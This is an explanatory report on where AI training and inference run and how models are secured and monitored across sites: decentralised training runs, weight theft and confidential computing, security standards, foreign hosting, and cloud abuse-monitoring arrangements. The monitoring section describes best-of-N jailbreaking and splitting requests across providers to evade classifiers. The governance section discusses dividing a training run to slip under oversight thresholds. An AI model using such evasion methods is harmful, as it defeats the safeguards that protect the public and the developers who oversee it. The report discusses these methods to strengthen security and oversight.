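Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds of computing. Over a 100 Gb/s line, the chips would then wait 160 seconds for the data transfer, so they would be busy only 6% of the time. At 10 Tb/s they would wait 1.6 seconds and be busy 86% of the time, and engineers can avoid some of that wait by sending data while the chips are still computing. A company needs dedicated fibre for that much capacity. A company without it can have the sites exchange results less often. If each site took 500 steps between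 exchanges, a 100 Gb/s line would hold up the chips for 160 seconds in every 5,160, or about 3% of the time. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse.

### One fleet for training and customers

Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, which opened in October 2025, connects directly to the first Fairwater site in Wisconsin over dedicated fibre. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles (about 1,130 km), so a signal's round trip takes at least 11 ms. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it built so far from the first site because of land and power. It reserved the network for AI traffic, combining new fibre with fibre it had bought years earlier, and plans to connect more sites.

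Microsoft also wants to move work between training and inference. It says the design offers "fungibility across the AI lifecycle", from training frontier models to running them for customers around the world. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* says the network lets the company allocate different AI jobs dynamically, which keeps more of its GPUs busy.

It is less clear how often a single job will use both sites. Microsoft's executives describe a network of sites supporting one training job, whereas Data Center Frontier expects pre-training to stay mostly within one site. It says reinforcement learning could run on another campus, and evaluation and synthetic data generation could run wherever there was room. Neither of Microsoft's announcements names a model that the company trained across both sites.

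Training across such a distance can work. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights on about 3,000 GPUs, split between two data centres about 1,000 km apart, and kept over 96% of the speed it got from a single site. That loss of less than 4% is within the 1–5% penalty that Loizeau estimated for Meta. But Microsoft is planning for hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and a result from 3,000 doesn't show how the penalty grows with the number of GPUs.

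A company doesn't need a site like Fairwater to switch machines between training and inference. DeepSeek described doing this in early 2025, in an overview of the system that serves its V3 and R1 models. It used all of the system's machines for inference during the day, when demand was high, and moved some of them to research and training at night. Inspections at noon and midnight would therefore have found some of the same chips doing different work.

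Cloud companies now sell inference capacity for use in training. Fireworks AI says Cursor reused production inference for rollouts, and describes inference capacity as a resource that production and training can share. Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* describes a service that runs AI labs' rollouts on the same infrastructure that serves products such as Notion. The lab runs its own trainer, and new weights reach Baseten's clusters around the world in under 40 seconds. Both companies are advertising, so the speeds and savings they report are probably close to the best case, but the arrangement is simple because a rollout and a customer's request use the same kind of software and chip. An official who classed these buildings as inference sites would overlook the training they support.

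### One run across many sites or many owners

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across data centres that are far apart. The paper's example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and a run across both Fairwater sites would be another. In decentralised training, a community contributes the machines and no central organisation coordinates them. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that contributors trained over the internet.

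Decentralised runs mostly rely on infrequent exchanges. In Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, each of $R$ participants starts a round with the same weights $\theta$ and takes 30 steps alone, ending with its own version $\theta_r$. The participants then share the differences $\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r$ and all make the same update,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\widehat{\Delta}_r,$$

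where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\widehat{\Delta}_r$ is a compressed version of $\Delta_r$. The compression keeps only the 64 largest values in every block of 4,096, rounds each to two bits, and saves what it left out for later rounds. It shrinks the data more than 146-fold, so each participant uploads about 2 GB per round instead of nearly 290 GB.

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest decentralised training run completed by late 2026. The model has 72 billion weights, and anyone with suitable hardware could join the training without asking permission. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), about 20 participants took part, each with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on some other tests. LLaMA-2 came out in 2023, and Import AI also compares Covenant-72B to a model from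 2023 or 2024.

Some later runs used bigger models but did far less training. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a run with a 100-billion-weight model on 48 GPUs in five American data centres, which his team stopped after two days because of the cost. Kryś and colleagues would probably call this run distributed, because one team arranged all the machines. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* on a demonstration with 176 billion weights on four machines. *Agora* (2026) instead describes a run with a much smaller model on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs.

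The table compares four of these runs, using the common rule that training takes about six calculations per weight for each token.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Approximate calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Pluralis-8B, the *Agora* model | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ |
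| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ |

Covenant-72B used about 700 times as much computing as Orion-100B, and about a twentieth of the $10^{25}$ calculations at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

#### What this does to oversight

Kryś and colleagues worry that a developer could avoid such a threshold by dividing a run into pieces. For example, it could split a run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ calculations equally between four cloud companies, each of which would see only $5 \times 10^{24}$. The companies could notice the pieces exchanging data only if they shared information, and the exchanges can be rare, since during INTELLECT-1's training they happened every 38 minutes.

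They also worry that decentralised training could spread powerful models to more people, make training harder to detect, and leave no one a government could order to stop. They add that no project had yet become fully decentralised. Covenant-72B still relied on a central validator, which chose which participants' updates counted in each round, and on storage run by one company, Cloudflare, to pass the updates along. An order to either would probably have interrupted the run, but each participant had a full copy of the weights and could have started again without the validator or Cloudflare.

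A training run can continue after some of its sites drop out. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small experiment in which three supercomputers trained a model with 0.6 billion weights. Frontier in Tennessee and LUMI in Finland trained together and then dropped out, and Snellius in the Netherlands continued the run alone.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think people exaggerate the danger. Their Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing power. Small sites would also need a lot of fibre between them, which is hard to lay in secret. Kryś and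 colleagues agree that the number of chips still matters and expect large cloud companies to stay ahead.

For pre-training, Heim and Pilz seem to be right so far, given how small the decentralised runs have been. The argument from fibre is weaker for reinforcement learning, because Cursor kept its clusters up to date using only ordinary cloud storage. Transformer's article itself warns that reinforcement learning could make training harder to track. Counting chips would still work, as long as governments counted rented chips by customer and included chips used only for rollouts.

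### Work that a model does before release

Internal use, such as coding and research by the developer's own staff, is also inference, but it can run at the training site. The weights are already there, and most of this work does not need servers near the staff. A developer therefore has little technical reason to copy an unreleased model to a site near users, unless the training site has no spare capacity.

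The hypothetical developer with one training campus and 30 inference sites might have 2,000 of its staff each run ten agents on a new model for three months before release. The campus would then be running 20,000 agents, while none of the inference sites would hold a copy of the model. Rules for services to the public wouldn't yet apply, and rules for training might not apply either if the developer had already finalized the weights. Yet those agents could be writing the code that trains the next model.

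Internal use also needs different safeguards from rollouts, even when both run on the same chips. Cursor can isolate its training environments, and it sends all their internet traffic through a service that enforces restrictions. An agent that works for the developer's staff often needs access to the company's real code and permission to change it, so monitoring that agent is a separate problem.

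Testing before release can also move the weights. To evaluate a version of Composer 2 during training, Cursor's system automatically assigned GPUs and sent them the weights from the training cluster, across regions. A rule written on the assumption that a model stays at its training site until release would miss these copies.

### Which controls can follow a place

A government can apply hardware controls to a particular site. It can require guards and locks, inspect the building, count the chips inside, or cut the power. These measures work whatever the chips are doing, so they apply at Fairwater both when it trains a model and when it serves customers. But a government can learn little about a developer's total capacity from the chip count for one building, so somebody has to add up all the chips that each company owns or rents.

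Rules about the purpose of a computation have to apply wherever the work runs. A limit on training compute has to include rollouts on a cloud company's inference machines, and a monitoring rule has to specify whether it covers customers, staff or rollouts. An order to stop a training run has to reach whoever controls the trainer, or every participant if nobody does. Weight security requires both physical security rules for each building, such as rules about locks, and a duty to protect every copy of the weights, including those on rollout clusters and in cloud storage.

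Officials can't reliably tell which rules apply by looking for one large, power-hungry cluster. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that when training is split across sites that rarely exchange data, each site can look like ordinary computing, and that many small inference sites together may do as much work as one large one. To know what a site is doing, officials will need the operator's records or measurements taken inside the building.

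## Protecting the weights when they are copied to many sites

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, and can take it from any site that holds one. The hypothetical developer with one training campus and 30 inference sites has 31 such sites, and other organisations run 12 of them. The weights travel from the campus to the chips that serve customers, and different people could read them at different points on the way.

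### From the training cluster to the serving chips

The weights start out unencrypted in the memory of the training chips. The developer saves snapshots of them to storage and eventually picks one to release. A careful developer encrypts that snapshot before sending it to the inference sites, where servers decrypt it and load it into their chips.

| Where the weights are | Who could read them | Main defences |
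|---|---|---|
| Memory of the training chips | Engineers who run the job, and whoever operates the machines | Limits on who can run code there; guards and locks |
| Snapshots in storage | Researchers who test them, and anyone with both the file and its key | Encryption; a second person's approval for access |
| Network between sites | Anyone who taps the line and has the key | Encryption; caps on outgoing data |
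| Disk at the inference site | Anyone with both the file and its key | Encryption; strict control of the key |
| Ordinary memory of the server | The operator's administrators, or an intruder with their powers | Confidential computing |
| Memory of the serving chips | The same people, and anyone who can attach equipment to the hardware | Confidential computing; tamper protection; guards and locks |

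Encryption works well while the weights are stored on a disk or sent over a cable. The developer then has to guard a key of a few dozen bytes instead of terabytes of weights. The key is easier to lock up than the weights, but also much easier to smuggle out. Encryption stops helping when a chip has to use the weights, because the chip needs the decrypted numbers. Some methods can calculate with numbers that stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as not yet practical for large models.

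Some copies never follow this path. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the practice would probably decline. Most of the defences in the table don't protect a copy on a laptop.

### What each kind of site has to protect

A training site holds more worth stealing than an inference site does. Besides the newest weights, it has intermediate versions, unreleased models, code and training data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls this an unprecedented concentration of value. Some of the intermediate versions have also not yet been trained to refuse requests, so a thief would have no such training to undo.

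The methods behind a model are harder to protect than its weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), an insider can pass on some methods in a brief conversation, and a visitor can pick them up from a screen. Many researchers at a training site need to see the methods and change the code often, so the developer can't simply freeze the software and keep people out.

An inference site usually holds finished models. Its staff maintain the machines but don't need to read the weights, and the software changes less often than at a training site. However, the site has to accept requests from strangers. RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, including requests that trick the serving software into running an attacker's code. An attacker can also pose as a customer and train another model to imitate the answers, a method called distillation. Closing some inference sites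 wouldn't stop distillation, because the attacker could use any site that is still open.

The size of the weights helps protect them at both kinds of site. Nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that a file that large is harder to take out unnoticed. A developer can make theft harder still by installing hardware that limits outgoing data.

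Suppose an inference site sends 1,000 answers a second, each of 4 kilobytes, and its hardware caps outgoing data at that rate, 4 megabytes a second. A thief who took over the whole connection would need 5.8 days to send out a 2-terabyte (TB) model, and customers would notice that their answers had stopped. A thief who used only 1% of the connection would need about 19 months. If a training campus sent out ten answers a second, it could set its cap 100 times lower, so a thief would need about 19 months even with the whole connection.

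Caps give less protection against someone who has broken into many sites at once. The copies are identical, so a thief inside all 29 of the developer's connected inference sites could take a different part of the file from each. At 1% of each connection, the theft would take about 20 days instead of 19 months. Some of the security experts RAND interviewed called caps extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly hamper legitimate use. Both could be right about different sites, since a cap is a much stronger defence where little data needs to leave.

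### The chance that a thief gets at least one copy

If each of $n$ sites has a chance $p$ of losing a copy to a thief in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each of 30 inference sites has a 1% chance per year of having the weights stolen, the chance of a theft from at least one site is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or about 26%, in one year and 78% over five years. To bring the yearly chance across all 30 sites down to 1%, the developer would have to reduce the chance at each site to about 0.034%, or one in 3,000.

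In practice, the sites aren't independent. The developer's 18 inference sites probably run the same software, get their keys from the same system and are managed by the same engineers. The partner's 11 sites probably share staff and software too. A single stolen administrator password or flaw in the serving software could expose every copy an operator holds. The table uses only invented inputs to show how much the answer depends on such details.

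| Assumption | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| 30 independent sites, 1% each | 26% |
| 30 sites with one shared flaw, 1% in total, and no other risk | 1% |
| 29 sites at 0.1% and one careless site at 10% | 12.6% |
| 30 sites at 0.1% each, plus a 5% risk from shared systems | 7.8% |
| 10 sites at 0.1% each, plus a 5% risk from shared systems | 5.9% |
| 30 sites at 0.1% each, plus a 2.5% risk from shared systems | 5.4% |

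If all the risk comes from one flaw, as in the second row, thieves can steal the weights from every site or from none, and 30 stolen copies are no worse than one. The 1% in that row is still a weak argument for sharing everything, because a shared system is unlikely to be as safe as a single isolated site. It has to be reachable from all the sites, more people work on it, and an attacker can spend years on it knowing that success would give access to every site.

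The last three rows suggest where a developer should focus its effort. Closing 20 of the 30 sites lowers the risk from 7.8% to 5.9%. Halving the risk from shared systems lowers it further, to 5.4%, and keeps all the sites open. In the third row, 29 sites are ten times safer than those in the first row, but the one careless site accounts for most of the risk. RAND likewise notes that an otherwise well-defended company can lose its weights through one less secure copy.

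The number of copies is only a rough guide to how exposed the weights are, because thirty well-isolated sites could be safer than a single campus where thousands of people can access them.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is hardware protection meant to keep the weights unreadable to a machine's operator while the machine uses them. The protected area is a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The server's own operating system can't read the enclave's memory, and the hardware turns off the debugging tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running program. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights reach the enclave as follows:

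1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays in a key management system.
2. The operator stores the encrypted weights and starts an enclave on one of its servers.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs a statement containing it. This is attestation. The statement also contains a temporary public key, and only the enclave has the matching private key.
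4. The enclave sends the statement and the encrypted data key to the key management system.
5. The key management system checks that the fingerprint belongs to approved software. It then decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and starts to answer requests.

The operator handles the file at every stage but never sees the weights unencrypted. A developer could use this design at the partner's 11 sites, where it would otherwise have to trust the partner's administrators.

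The AI chip needs protection too, since it is separate from the server's main processor. Some chips can decrypt the weights themselves. With others, the main processor decrypts them in its own enclave and passes them to the chip over an encrypted channel. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that even Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on an enclave in the main processor for part of their protection.

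#### Keys, software and cost

With confidential computing, the developer still has to protect a few things very well, and all sites share most of them. One is the key management system. The cloud company's own system is the most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account on AWS could find the encrypted weights, change the policy on the key and decrypt them. A developer can instead run its own key system on its own machines, but then has to build it securely and protect the connection to it. It can also keep the key inside the enclave, which is more secure but harder to engineer.

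The enclave's software is another shared weak point, because the same program may run at all the sites and can read the weights. If an attacker tampered with the tools that build the program, every site would load the altered version, and attestation would confirm it as genuine if the developer had unknowingly approved it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the model's owner and the cloud company both inspect the source code. They can then build the program separately and check that the results match.

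How much encryption slows the machines depends mainly on how much data they have to encrypt and decrypt. A server loads the weights once, when it starts. If encryption cut the loading speed from 50 gigabytes a second to 10, loading 2 TB would take 200 seconds instead of 40. Each request after that would involve only a few kilobytes. Machines that generate rollouts would face the loading delay more often, because they receive new weights after each training step.

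Large models also run on many chips that exchange data constantly, so encrypting the links between chips could add more overhead than encrypting the weights as they are loaded. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic doesn't cover these links, but Thiergart and colleagues would require chips to encrypt them in hardware.

People with physical access to the hardware have defeated some versions of confidential computing. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a partner's remote administrator than against someone who controls the building, and guards and locks still matter at sites that use it.

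### What security standards require

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Later proposals still use them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers; tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
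| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware caps on output; confidential computing where available |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

RAND advised companies to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, starting at SL2, because many other protections depend on knowing where the copies are. It didn't set a maximum number of sites. The experts it consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that much was unnecessary or impossible.

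RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND exempted copies that serve customers from the isolation rule and called for more research into how to protect them. That exemption would cover most copies at inference sites.

#### What one developer has promised

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. The company limited how much data could leave its systems, required two people to approve certain actions, and controlled the software on staff computers. These measures were meant to stop thieves who don't work for a state, so the protection is closer to SL3 than to SL4.

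The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic feared falling behind competitors that didn't take the same precautions, and that the company kept its existing protections. Anthropic itself promises to maintain those protections in some areas and to fund ambitious security research.

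These requirements depend on the model, so they apply at every site that holds its weights. A model that needed SL4 would need it at the training campus and all 30 inference sites, including the 12 that other organisations operate.

#### Isolated training sites

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is mainly for a company whose models are close to automating AI research. Such a company might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

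The draft puts training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay within that network in smaller "Weight Enclaves". These are isolated groups of machines, not the protected memory used in confidential computing. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility. A company may have several enclaves but can't connect them directly by network. Hardware caps the data leaving each enclave, and people have to carry anything larger on encrypted disks.

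This would rule out much of the distributed work companies now do. Cursor's rollout clusters, for example, downloaded new weights after every training step. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative alternative in which sites could exchange results on disks once a day. If a step takes 15 to 20 minutes, machines that receive new weights once a day could fall 70 to 100 steps behind. The draft leaves open whether any long-distance link can be secure enough against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

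It also rules out serving ordinary customers, since the isolated network can't contain anything open to the public. A company could meet the draft standard at its training campus and still have the same weights at 30 less secure sites. To get the full benefit, it would have to keep its most dangerous models internal or build inference sites with similar protection.

#### Isolated inference sites

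RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes inference sites of that kind. They would use data diodes, which physically limit data to one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. RAND says that companies could build such sites now with proven technology. It was much less hopeful about SL5 in 2024. The new design is feasible because the sites do less, with fixed software, limited connections and few people allowed in. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials. These limits would suit the hypothetical developer's air-gapped government installation, but not a public chatbot that changes every few weeks.

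Governments haven't yet turned these proposals into a common standard. IAPS notes that none exists specifically for AI data centres and recommends that Western governments develop one in phases. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the US standards agency, examines threats to both training and inference sites but offers only basic recommendations.

### Hosting weights in other countries

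A foreign site adds risks that locks and encryption can't fully remove. An August 2026 Brookings paper groups them into four concerns: theft, sabotage or covert access; the powers of the host government; dependence on the host; and physical attack. The paper is the start of a longer project and doesn't estimate how likely any of these is. The work is supported by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which has data centres around the world.

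Dependence is the slowest of these dangers to appear. Large data centres are expensive to build and hard to move, so if American companies put much of their capacity in one country, its government could use that as leverage in a dispute. Brookings compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it doesn't expect AI data centres to become so concentrated. The danger is greater for a training campus than for one inference site among 30, because the developer can send customers' requests elsewhere but may have no other place to continue a large training run.

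The host government is also better placed than most attackers to steal the weights. RAND's 2024 security levels largely assume that a foreign state is trying to steal weights in secret. RAND warned that companies would find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil. A host government can demand entry, pressure local staff or, in an extreme case, send soldiers, who would have the physical access that commercial confidential computing isn't designed to withstand. The announced terms for the Abu Dhabi campus don't specify how anyone would secure the weights.

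Brookings argues that the risk depends on the country, the operator and the work. It doesn't conclude that companies should keep everything at home, but asks "which assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions". One approach was the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced models under export control. A developer could take the easier step of sending older or less capable models to riskier countries and keeping unreleased models out of them.

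### Drone strikes and the loss of data

The Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 showed the physical risk to data centres. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE directly and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. AWS divides each of its cloud regions, groups of linked data centres in one area, into availability zones that are meant to fail separately. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

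On 15 September, AWS announced that it couldn't recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its backup design could withstand. Backup copies in the same region weren't independent because one cause could reach them all, and thefts aren't independent for much the same reason.

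In *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Haranas (2026) quotes AWS as saying that most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. Distant copies protected these customers from the loss of a site, although each extra copy also gives thieves another target.

AWS reported lost data, not stolen data, and protecting against loss requires a different number of copies than protecting against theft. If two sites each had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a year, the chance of losing both would be one in 10,000. Two or three copies in distant places are therefore enough to preserve the weights. The hypothetical developer has 30 inference copies because it needs chips in many places to serve its customers. If it lost one site, it would lose some capacity but not the model. The other sites could serve that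 site's customers only if they had spare chips, and an AWS partner told Haranas that inference capacity was scarce.

A backup copy can be less exposed than a serving copy because the developer can keep it encrypted on a disk, store the key elsewhere, and never load it into a chip. Such backups are particularly useful for a training campus, where a strike could destroy months of work if all the snapshots were in one place. The encryption also protects the weights if a building is wrecked and strangers can reach the disks.

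The key also needs a backup, and protecting it from theft can make losing it more likely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a version in which the key stays in the memory of an enclave that never shuts down. This makes the key very hard to steal, but a power failure would erase it. If the developer kept its only key this way on the training campus, one strike on the campus's power supply could leave every other site unable to open its encrypted copy of the weights after its next restart.

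## Monitoring how a model is used at each kind of site

Guards and encryption can stop people from stealing a model, but a paying customer can misuse one without stealing it. To catch misuse, someone has to look at customers' requests and the model's answers. A hosted service can do this at several points, which different companies may run.

### One request, from login to review

When a customer sends a request to one of the hypothetical developer's 30 inference sites, the service checks the customer's key or password and links the request to an account. An input classifier, a smaller model that recognises prohibited requests, can block the request. If the request passes, the large model generates an answer while an output classifier checks the text and can stop it partway. The service may then store the request and the answer in a log. Later, software searches the log for patterns, and a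 person may review what it flags.

| Step | Where it can run | Who can read the request or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Anywhere | Nobody needs to, because the check uses only the account's credentials |
| Input classifier | Beside the model or at a distant gateway | Whoever runs the classifier |
| Model | The inference site | The site's operator, unless confidential computing prevents it |
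| Output classifier | Usually beside the model | Whoever runs the classifier |
| Log | Wherever law and contract allow | Whoever holds the log and its key |
| Later review | Anywhere with access to the log | Reviewers from the cloud company, the developer or the customer |

Only the model has to be at the inference site. An output classifier 3,200 km away that checked an answer in 20 pieces would delay the answer by about 32 ms if the model kept writing while it waited for each result. If the model stopped each time, the delay would be 640 ms, or about 3% of a 20-second answer.

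Logs are also easy to move. A site that sends out 1,000 answers a second, each of 4 kilobytes, produces about 10 terabytes (TB) of answers in 30 days, and a line carrying 4 megabytes a second could copy them to another continent as the model writes them. But copying every answer would double the site's outgoing traffic, so the developer would have to double the cap on outgoing data that slows down weight theft. A thief who took over the whole connection could then send out a 2 TB model in 2.9 days instead of 5.8. Keeping the log at the site avoids the need to raise the cap.

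The identity check confirms only that someone has the right credentials for an account, so a thief with a stolen password passes it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without watching for unusual behaviour.

#### Why someone has to read the log later

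Serious misuse is so rare that a classifier's false alarms far outnumber the real cases it catches. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are seriously harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a reviewer can check 200 a day, the service needs about 50 reviewers to check every flag. Most services therefore have software sort the flags first. Microsoft, for example, uses AI models to review samples of suspicious traffic and adds human reviewers when necessary.

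Some attacks also look harmless one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation independently has a 0.5% chance of working, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 500 succeeds. A classifier that checks each request separately and keeps no record can't detect repeated attempts by the same person. The pattern is obvious in a log, as long as all the attempts are in the same one.

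### Control of the path matters more than distance

The hypothetical developer's engineers can monitor their own 18 inference sites equally well from any distance, because every request passes through software they control. At the partner cloud's 11 sites, they see only what the partner agrees to pass on. They see nothing at the air-gapped government installation, and would see nothing even if it were across the street from the developer's head office.

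Running the classifiers is also different from reading the log. A developer can supply a classifier to a partner that runs it without sending back any text. The classifier would block most of the requests the developer wants blocked, but the developer wouldn't learn who sent them or what the senders tried next.

When several companies run the same model, attackers can also hide by splitting their requests among them. If someone sent 250 variations of a prompt through the developer's service and another 250 through a partner's, each company would see only half of the attempts. Even 250 near-identical prompts would probably raise an alarm. But if the attacker split a slow hacking campaign into ordinary-looking programming tasks, each company might see nothing unusual unless they compared user accounts or shared warnings.

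### How developers and clouds divide the work

Anthropic handles every step between prompt and answer on its own service. Since 9 June 2026, it has required prompts and answers from its strongest models, which it calls covered models, to be stored for 30 days. This includes business customers who previously had zero data retention, meaning the service stored nothing after answering. Anthropic says its staff cannot read these conversations by default. If its software flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years.

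The policy covers the same models on partner clouds, but the three big clouds apply it differently.

#### Amazon Bedrock

For earlier Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, customers' requests stayed inside AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that this changed in June, when customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let AWS send their prompts and the models' answers to Anthropic. Anthropic could keep this data for 30 days and have people review it.

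By October AWS had stopped sharing customers' text with Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the data itself for up to 30 days, and its own staff do any human review Anthropic requires. Customers must accept this to use Fable on Bedrock. Anthropic still decides which customers can have zero retention for Claude models, so it can insist on monitoring without receiving the text. The drawback is that AWS's reviewers see only what happens on AWS.

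The rules also vary by model. For most OpenAI models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that only traffic flagged by a classifier is stored. It exempts OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption seems sensible, because someone who wanted to avoid having their traffic stored could run those models elsewhere.

#### Google Cloud

Google Cloud's logging rules depend on the model. For most Google models, it may log a prompt and keep it for up to 90 days if a classifier finds it suspicious. For one version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work, it may log prompts and answers and keep them for up to 30 days in the customer's own cloud environment. For the strongest models from other developers, including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs everything and keeps it for up to 30 days, and both Google and the developer run software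 that searches the logs for abuse.

Customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google Cloud must agree to share data with Anthropic. Anthropic says the stored data remains in Google's cloud, so "sharing" may mean that Anthropic's software analyses it there. In August, Google Cloud named only itself as the operator of the search tools. Anthropic's role seems to have grown on Google Cloud in the same months that it shrank on Bedrock.

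#### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft's Foundry service uses opposite arrangements for OpenAI's models and Anthropic's. Microsoft hosts the OpenAI models, monitors them for abuse and doesn't give OpenAI the prompts or answers. Claude on Foundry is an Anthropic service that customers buy through Microsoft. Anthropic runs some Claude models on Microsoft's machines, but according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, it runs Fable and Mythos only on its own infrastructure.

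When Claude runs on Microsoft's machines, any text Anthropic keeps stays there, including text it has flagged for its own review. Classifier scores, account identifiers and usage records go to Anthropic's systems elsewhere. Anthropic can use these to notice when an account keeps triggering a classifier, without having to move the customer's text to another company's cloud.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who usually keeps the log | Who can review flagged text |
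|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google, with automated analysis by Anthropic too |
| Claude Opus on Microsoft's machines | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models on Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Air-gapped installation | The customer | The customer, if anyone | The customer |
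| Downloaded weights on a private machine | The user | The user, if anyone | The user |

A model's developer is therefore a poor guide to who monitors its use. Anthropic's staff may review flagged requests to Claude Opus on Microsoft's cloud, while AWS's staff review those to Claude Fable on Amazon's.

#### Where requests and logs go

The location of a customer's endpoint, the address to which it sends requests, doesn't determine where the model runs. In July, InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quoted a user whose Claude endpoint was in Sweden but whose requests could run anywhere because they used a deployment type called Global Standard. Another user said a big Dutch bank had banned Claude on Foundry for this reason. By late November, Anthropic still offered only two options for where requests on Foundry could run, worldwide or within the United States.

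For the OpenAI models, Microsoft also offers a European Union zone. Under its worldwide option, a model in another part of the world may process a European customer's request, but any text that Microsoft stores for abuse monitoring stays in the region the customer chose. If Bedrock sends a request to another region, AWS instead keeps the stored copy in the region that processed it.

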